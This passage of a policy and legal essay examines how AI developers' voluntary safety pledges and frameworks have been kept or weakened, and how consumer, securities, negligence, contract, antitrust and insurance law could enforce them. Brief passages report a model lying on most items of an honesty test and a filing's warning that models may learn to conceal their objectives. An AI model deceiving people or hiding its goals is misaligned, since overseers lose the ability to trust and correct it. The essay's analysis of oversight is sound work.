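Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model. A thief who copies the weights has the model. The researchers give two averages for this commitment because they list Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another, but it ranks last on either average. The top score, for watermarking, is inflated because many companies earned full marks without making any audio or image models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

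All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with CAISI. They were also the only ones to show that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitments listed. This suggests that companies kept the promises that took little effort or helped sales. Rewards for reporting flaws don't fit the pattern, because eight companies scored zero even though a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

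Scores based on public disclosure can understate how well companies behave. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The low score for weight security may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

The scores can also overstate compliance. Wang and colleagues used only what companies chose to disclose, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

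The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 earned the same point as one that started because of the White House commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect this is because the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

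### What the Seoul signatories published

One of the Seoul commitments is easier to check because it required a document by a certain date. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and which it would consider intolerable. The law firm Freshfields notes that the companies agreed to release details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

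By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, presumably including IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

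The deadline may have helped. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But a deadline does not guarantee a good document. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and completed it in August, six months after its own deadline.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice from the 12 on each criterion would score 54%. The scores rate the documents against a demanding standard that no company promised to meet, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke most of its Seoul commitments.

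Most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework permits a company either to pause or to continue, outsiders cannot catch the company breaking it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Several judge risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all fall together.

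Companies can also weaken the wording of a promise later. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain circumstances, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI may have improved its internal practice while simplifying the public text, but the company gave no reasons that would show whether it had.

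In the August version of its policy, xAI made one precise promise, which was not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent. The precise threshold made the conflict visible within days, but xAI alone decided which models it covered.

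### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this violated both the 2023 White House commitments and the promises Google had made at an international summit in 2024.

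A week later Google published a six-page card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Google had said a fuller technical report would accompany the model's final version, and it published a longer report in late June.

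In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But Google told Time that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it.

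Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a release. Google called the early version a preview. Its card was three weeks late if deployment begins when the public can first use a model, but early if it begins with the finished product. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the first definition, publish evaluations on a fixed schedule, and name every government agency and outside tester involved. Other companies faced such complaints too. Nolan notes that Meta published a similarly thin card for Llama 4, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

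Public criticism probably had some effect. The card appeared within a week of Fortune's report, and the reference to outside testers followed 12 days later, though Google may have been planning to publish anyway. By then the model had been available for weeks, so the criticism could improve the documentation but not affect the release.

A similar argument followed in February 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first said that those of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had run more. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep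 Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing supports that inference but does not prove it. Whichever model it ran on, outsiders had no new evaluation to read when the upgraded product appeared.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A developer can publish a model card on time with very little effort or expense. If it pauses development while competitors continue, it could lose a large part of its business, so a promise to pause is a much harder test of whether reputation alone can make a company keep its promises.

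Anthropic had made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a specified level of capability, Anthropic would introduce the corresponding safeguards or pause. Anthropic made this promise unilaterally, but from October 2024 it reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer reached one of those levels without equivalent safeguards.

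Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed this unilateral commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry, including on when to consider a pause, and does not commit to following them on its own. This went further than the May 2025 revision, which Rost cites as evidence that nobody outside the company could demand an explanation. This time Anthropic explained its changes at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast its openness with unexplained changes by other developers.

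Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed the capability threshold could force the company into a ruinous delay, so staff had a strong reason to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

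Karnofsky's argument applies to any demanding promise that a company polices itself. The more the company would lose from an unfavourable test result, the less trustworthy the test becomes, because the people running it work for the company. An outside evaluator could reduce that problem but not Kaplan's, since an honest unfavourable result would still leave Anthropic waiting while others continued.

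In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the industry of changing its standards after setting them and urged Anthropic to restore its commitment. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Kaplan's explanation is similar, but Gallagher concludes that companies need common standards written by others.

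Anthropic's revision was easy to see, and nobody disputed who had made it, but any harm to the company's reputation is harder to find. In July 2026 the institute still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in its index, with a C+, the same grade as the previous winter. The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. When the leading companies all weaken their promises, a customer or recruit who objects has no obviously better developer to choose, and a company that weakens its own may still rank first.

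Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Until those competitors agree, the promise does not require either company to slow down. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

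In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as its chief executive had proposed, regardless of what its competitors do. OpenAI also promised to admit such evaluators. Outsiders can test these promises by asking who the evaluators are, when they started and what they may inspect. They can also ask whether evaluators may publish their findings without the company's permission, because otherwise their presence would do little to help outsiders learn of a breach.

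### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried something similar after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In the late 1980s its trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on safety and pollution. For years the association did not penalise members that adopted the codes on paper and changed little else.

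In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic release reports that federal law requires industrial facilities to file, and adjusted for size, line of business and the toxicity of the chemicals. Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, firms could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

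AI developers that sign a joint commitment have the same opportunity. The comparison is imperfect because toxic emissions are continuous and measurable, while the worst AI accidents would be rare, so an AI company could be careless for years before anyone saw the harm. King and Lenox also had data that the law required both members and non-members to report. Wang and colleagues relied on what AI companies chose to publish about themselves, and had no group of non-signatories for comparison.

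The chemical association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors. King and Lenox's data end before that change, so their finding applies to self-regulation without audits. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire auditors, but they have not promised to penalise a member whose auditor finds that its controls do not work.

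## How existing law can enforce a public promise

A court or regulator can sometimes penalise a company for breaking a safety promise under general laws that predate AI. There are four ways to do this under American law. Only contract law penalises the breach of the promise itself, and it is the hardest of the four to apply to a public pledge. In the other three, the promise is evidence of a different wrong, such as misleading customers or taking less care than a reasonable firm would.

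| Route | What the complainant must prove | Who may sue | Usual remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, FTC Act | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers | The FTC | An order, with fines for violating it later | A first offence seldom leads to a fine |
| Prospectus liability, Securities Act | A false or misleading statement of material fact | Buyers of the registered shares | Compensation for the fall in the shares' value | Vague or aspirational claims rarely count |
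| Negligence | A duty of care, unreasonable conduct, causation and harm | The injured person | Damages | Showing that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm |
| Contract | A binding agreement and a breach | The parties | Damages | A pledge usually involves no exchange |

### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

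The FTC has often based cases on a company's own published policy. The hotel group Wyndham claimed on its website that it protected customers' data with industry-standard practices, including encryption and firewalls. Hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009 and, according to the FTC, obtained the payment-card details of more than 619,000 people. The agency sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text and lacked the protections it advertised. A federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the deception claim in 2014, and the following year an appeals court upheld the agency's separate power to treat poor data security as unfair. Wyndham then settled. It accepted 20 years of obligations, including annual security audits, but paid no fine, and no court ruled on whether it had deceived its customers.

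An AI developer that describes its safety practices to the public takes a similar risk. On its Transparency Hub, for example, Anthropic publishes information about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. If a developer says it is meeting a commitment that it is ignoring, the FTC can compare the claim with the company's records. A claim to be "working towards" a commitment is much harder to disprove. A developer can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic publicly replaced its original promise to pause. After that change, the FTC would have had difficulty arguing that later customers still relied on the original promise.

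Materiality could also be hard to prove. The FTC presumes that an express advertising claim is material, but a pledge at a White House ceremony is not obviously an advertisement. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care how the developer tests for biological risks. The FTC's case would be stronger if the developer repeated the pledge in its sales material.

Even a successful first case may cost the company little. The FTC can usually obtain an order for a first deception, but it generally needs a breach of an existing order or a specific rule before it can seek a civil penalty. In 2021 the Supreme Court also closed off one of the FTC's main ways of recovering customers' money. Breaching an order costs far more. Twitter accepted an order over its security practices in 2011, then paid $150 million in 2022 after the FTC accused it of breaching that order by using phone numbers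 collected for account security to target advertisements. In the compliance condition, a first case may therefore matter mainly because it raises *L* for later breaches.

The FTC is investigating whether AI companies have broken this law. On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, a senior official confirmed a broad inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

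In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The source also said the agency planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators may compare what the companies advertised with what they did. The subpoenas appear to be the latest public step and are not an accusation. Ferguson prefers cases about false claims and actual injuries, so a deception case would be easier for him to support than one based on dangerous capabilities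 alone.

States have their own consumer-protection laws, many of which allow attorneys general to seek fines for a first violation. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws in mid-October. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) under California's unfair competition law. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including computer systems, and they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. As reported, the claim concerns dangerous conduct more than broken promises, and the remedy they seek would go far beyond anything the companies promised.

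### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a prospectus that describes the business and its risks to investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if, when the statement took effect, it misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep its claims from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, although they have a defence if they investigated reasonably.

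This makes a safety claim in a prospectus riskier for the company than the same claim in a blog post. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and, in November, sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Suppose a safety claim in the filing turned out to be false, and the discovery drove the share price down to $60 (an invented figure). Someone who bought at $83 and sold at $60 could claim $23 a share. Someone who paid the first day's closing price of $97.17 could also claim only $23, because the law doesn't count anything paid above the offering price. If all 956 million shares qualified, the total would be about $22 billion.

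Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Buyers would also have to trace their shares to the registration statement, which becomes difficult once unregistered shares trade alongside them. And if skipping a test let the company release a profitable model early, the price might never fall below $83, and section 11 would then provide no damages.

Courts distinguish statements that an investor can check from general expressions of good intentions, which lawyers call puffery. Two cases under a related rule against securities fraud show the difference. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court dismissed a claim based partly on a health insurer's code of ethics, which stressed integrity and obeying the law. The statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. But in 2012 a judge let investors sue Massey Energy, a coal company that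 had promoted its safety record and published allegedly false accident rates before an explosion killed 29 of its miners. Massey's new owner later settled the case for $265 million.

Statements of opinion fall between these two. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that investors would have needed. If a developer writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" while hiding an internal test that the safeguards failed, it could be liable even if its executives believed the statement.

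Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). An investor could disprove that claim by showing that a programme did not exist. Showing that a criminal had got past it would not be enough, because a safeguard designed to block misuse can still fail to do so.

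The filing also contains an unusually long list of warnings. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that it might develop models too quickly to put adequate safety measures in place (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*), and that it may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model (The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

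Such warnings help investors and also protect Anthropic. An investor who has read that the company may not be able to evaluate its models properly will struggle to argue that it promised otherwise. But in a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, an appeals court held that warning about a possible problem can mislead investors if the company knows the problem has already occurred. So a warning that safety measures may fall behind would not necessarily protect a developer that knew they already had.

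In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but will not slow development on its own. If that reading is right, the September promise about evaluators now appears in a document investors can sue over. They would still have to show that the statement was false or misleading when the registration took effect. If Anthropic honestly intended to admit evaluators and changed its mind a year later, section 11 would probably not help them.

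Anthropic's shareholders may have another claim. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, as the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Under Delaware law, holders of 2% of a listed company's shares, or of $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce this duty. At the first day's closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. However, courts give directors wide discretion in striking this balance, and people harmed by a model cannot bring this claim unless they own enough shares.

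### Negligence and industry custom

People harmed by an AI system may not be customers or investors, so their most natural claim is negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it acted less carefully than a reasonable developer would, and that this caused their injury. A safety promise can help prove the second point, because it shows that the developer knew about a precaution and thought it worth taking.

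Other companies' practices are also evidence of what reasonable care requires. The leading American case on industry custom arose in March 1928, when two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York and a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. With one, their captains would have heard the storm warnings and could have taken shelter. The tug owner argued that most of the industry did not supply radios. In 1932 the appeals court judge Learned Hand rejected this defence and held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In Hand's view, custom is often good evidence of reasonable care, but courts make the final decision.

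If external audits were common among AI developers, skipping one would count against a developer in court. But a developer that follows common practice can still lose if the whole industry neglected a cheap and obvious precaution. Meeting a weak Accord standard would therefore not guarantee signatories legal protection.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand gave a formula for reasonable care, under which a firm is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. The formula resembles the compliance condition, but it counts everyone's losses, while *L* counts only the company's own. Suppose that an audit costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion break-in by one percentage point (invented figures). The audit prevents $50 million of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would pay for it even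 if no competitor did. Lawyers would dispute the one-percentage-point estimate, because nobody has good statistics on rare AI accidents.

This reasoning makes Ropes & Gray's prediction that government testing will become a standard of care plausible. Five leading developers already have testing agreements with CAISI, so a lawyer could point to a custom among companies that build the most capable models. Meta could be the obvious defendant, since coverage from May reported no such agreement with it. But the custom is to give officials access, and the public knows much less about how developers respond to the findings. The thresholds under the June executive order are also classified, so a jury might never learn whether a particular model met them.

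Causation would be even harder to prove. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and its developer had skipped government testing. The hospital must persuade the court that CAISI would have found the dangerous behaviour and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. CAISI cannot order either, so the court would have to guess what the developer would have chosen. The hospital might have more success arguing that the developer ignored a problem its own tests had found.

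No American court appears to have treated a voluntary AI framework or testing agreement as the standard of care, though courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue such a claim against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. That early ruling did not find the company liable, and it did not depend on any safety framework. For now, Ropes & Gray's prediction is based on how courts have treated custom in other industries.

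Of the legal routes, negligence also comes closest to compensating the public for a disaster. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models and that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Victims might therefore never collect everything a court awarded them.

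### Pledges and contracts

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in return for what the other gives, an exchange that American lawyers call consideration. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to apply. A court will not enforce an agreement if the parties made clear that it was not legally binding.

The White House and Seoul pledges and the Accord look weak on all of these points. The companies promised tests and safeguards, but the governments promised them no payment, licence or exemption from regulation in return. Some signatories may have hoped their promises would avoid a new law, but the governments did not agree to that. Trump's description of the Accord as "morally binding" would also help a company argue that nobody intended it to be legally binding.

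Courts sometimes enforce a company's promise even if nothing was given in return, provided that the company should have expected someone to rely on the promise and that person did so and was harmed as a result. A hospital that chose an AI supplier because of its safety pledge might try this argument. It would need evidence that the pledge influenced its decision, and it would be in a better position if it had written the promise into its contract with the supplier.

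A signed testing agreement is more like an ordinary contract. The developer provides access to a model, and CAISI might provide expertise, findings and a promise of confidentiality in return. NIST called its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, a label that officials often use for documents without legal force. A court would consider the terms rather than the label, but NIST's announcements only summarise them. If the agreement did bind the developer, CAISI could complain that the developer had withheld a model, but CAISI would have trouble putting a monetary value on the missed test. Judges are also reluctant to order companies to keep cooperating. Ending the agreement might be the government's only practical remedy.

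Members of the public probably could not enforce the agreement themselves. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that limited what they could charge certain clinics. A California county that ran such clinics sued the manufacturers, alleging that they had overcharged the clinics. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, even though the price limits existed for the clinics' benefit. Someone harmed by an untested AI model would have an even weaker connection to the agreement than the county did.

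Lying to CAISI is much riskier for a developer than refusing to cooperate. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the agency's programme is voluntary. Prosecutors could therefore charge an executive who gave officials fabricated test results, but declining the test is not an offence. Companies that sell to the government also face liability for fraud.

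### The incentive to promise less

All these routes give a company's lawyers a reason to make its promises less precise. A regulator or investor can use the company's records to disprove "we test every model for 30 days before release", but would find it almost impossible to disprove "we aim to test models appropriately". Saying nothing is often even safer, because American law does not generally require companies to publish every fact that might interest consumers or investors.

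Some recent wording fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry and describes the company's own plans with phrases such as "aim to". xAI changed "immediately" to "may" in its promise to notify law enforcement. This does not prove that fear of lawsuits motivated the wording. Anthropic gave other reasons for its revision, and xAI gave no reason.

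The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends looser commitments by arguing that their influence on policy "doesn’t rely on commitments being ironclad". A safety practice that many developers adopt can make later regulation easier even if each remains free to abandon it. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary practices as models for legislation, but looser commitments do not help an injured person or a misled investor who needs a definite statement to take to court.

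When public safety commitments are voluntary, the law tends to expose a company that makes detailed ones to more claims than a competitor that makes none. This can push companies towards vagueness, but a developer that wants to sell to cautious customers may gain more from a precise promise than it expects to lose in litigation. Legislators can also remove the option of saying nothing by requiring companies to publish safety policies and follow them.

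### Joint promises and antitrust law

A safety promise is less of a burden on each company when companies make it jointly, but antitrust law can penalise them for doing so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who overpay because of such an agreement can recover three times their loss.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and that most of the coordination took place on 12 September. That day, Amodei published his essay calling for industry-wide cooperation.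 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his proposals. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

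The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and courts require more than similar behaviour by competitors. But companies can form an illegal agreement in public, without a signed document or a secret meeting. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse, which could be difficult if the companies continued to release better models. Anthropic, for example, launched a new model ten days after Amodei's essay.

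If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to restrict development, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the association could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition was unsafe.

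A shared testing method is much easier to defend than a shared release schedule. Courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against their effects on competition, and common tests can help buyers compare products. But companies can abuse standards to exclude rivals. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied when makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 people recruited to vote against rival plastic conduit. The Accord's signatories would face a similar complaint if they adopted an expensive audit that added little safety but kept smaller developers out of the market.

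Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the developers "or at least" enabled them, according to Huamani. But government encouragement doesn't by itself protect companies from private antitrust suits, and only Congress could give them a general exemption from federal antitrust law.

The case has so far produced only an early procedural ruling. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether an agreement about safety would be illegal.

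## How insurers could require safety testing

An insurer can make a developer's safety promise part of its own contract, then enforce it without proving that the developer deceived the public or acted negligently. If a company that signed the Accord falsely states on its insurance application that it has had its external audit, the insurer can refuse to pay the company's claims or cancel the policy. This works only if insurers ask about safety and developers need the insurance.

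### From the application form to a cancelled policy

Underwriting usually begins with questions, because applicants know far more about their own risks than insurers do. Most insurers have so far asked little about AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on their customers' use of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. One exception is the insurer Beazley, whose underwriters now ask questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

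The insurer then has to decide how far to trust the answers. It can accept a signature, ask for documents or test the product. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that sell specialist AI policies often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Under one policy, the reinsurer Munich Re agrees an accuracy target with the customer for a particular use of AI and pays out if the model misses it. This suits a tool that screens mortgage applications, and Munich Re has evaluated and insured one. It would be much harder to agree a target for how rarely a model helps someone design a pathogen.

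Insurers can charge less to developers that test their models, but the discount is unlikely to cover the cost of an expensive audit unless the developer buys a great deal of insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability cover at between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay. At 3%, a policy with a $50 million limit costs $1.5 million. Even if audited developers got this policy for free, they would save far less than the $20 million cost of the audit in the earlier example. If, hypothetically, unaudited developers paid 10% of the limit and audited ones paid 5%, a developer would have to buy at least $400 million of cover to recoup the cost of the audit.

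Refusing cover can be a stronger threat than raising the premium, because a developer without insurance may lose a customer contract worth far more than the premium. The insurer can also set conditions. For example, it could require the developer to repeat its tests after every major update, and refuse to pay for an accident if the developer skipped them. It could check by sending inspectors or requiring new test results during the policy. If the policy instead excludes a type of accident, the exclusion usually applies however careful the policyholder was, so the insurer has no reason to check.

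An insurer that discovers a false answer on an application can ask a court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Travelers did this in July 2022, when it sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. When the company applied for cyber insurance, its chief executive signed a statement that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. After a ransomware attack on the company in May 2022, Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used this protection only for its firewall and not for its servers. In August the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so no judge ruled on the allegation.

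The case shows that an insurer can severely penalize a false statement about a safeguard. It also shows the weakness of relying on a signed statement, since Travelers found the alleged gap only after the attack. But if an insurer rescinds a developer's liability policy after an accident, the victims may have to collect from a company that cannot pay them.

David Sacks has suggested that insurance could strengthen the Accord in a similar way. According to Hindustan Times, he said an insurer might sometimes use a safety issue reported internally under the Accord to deny directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. Applications for this cover commonly ask whether executives know of anything that could lead to a claim. An executive who answered no after reading an alarming report from the company's safety team could lose that protection.

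That threat might encourage executives to fix problems or to keep them out of written reports. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers help their customers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden, and other research finding that directors-and-officers insurers often do little to prevent corporate misconduct.

### What insurers exclude and cover

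Most business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times. An insurer that provides silent cover has promised to pay for some AI accidents without asking about the risk or charging for it.

Many insurers want the option to stop covering AI-related losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. These policies also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The National Law Review describes what each exclusion removes from coverage.

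| ISO form | Part of the policy | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover as a whole | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, is suing Google for $110 million over business it says it lost because an AI-generated search summary falsely reported that a state attorney general was suing it (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). A business whose policy included form CG 40 48 would probably have to pay for its own defence and any damages in a similar case.

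By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS reports that most filings use the three ISO forms, so the total largely consists of the same few clauses filed by many insurers in many states. In April the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI.

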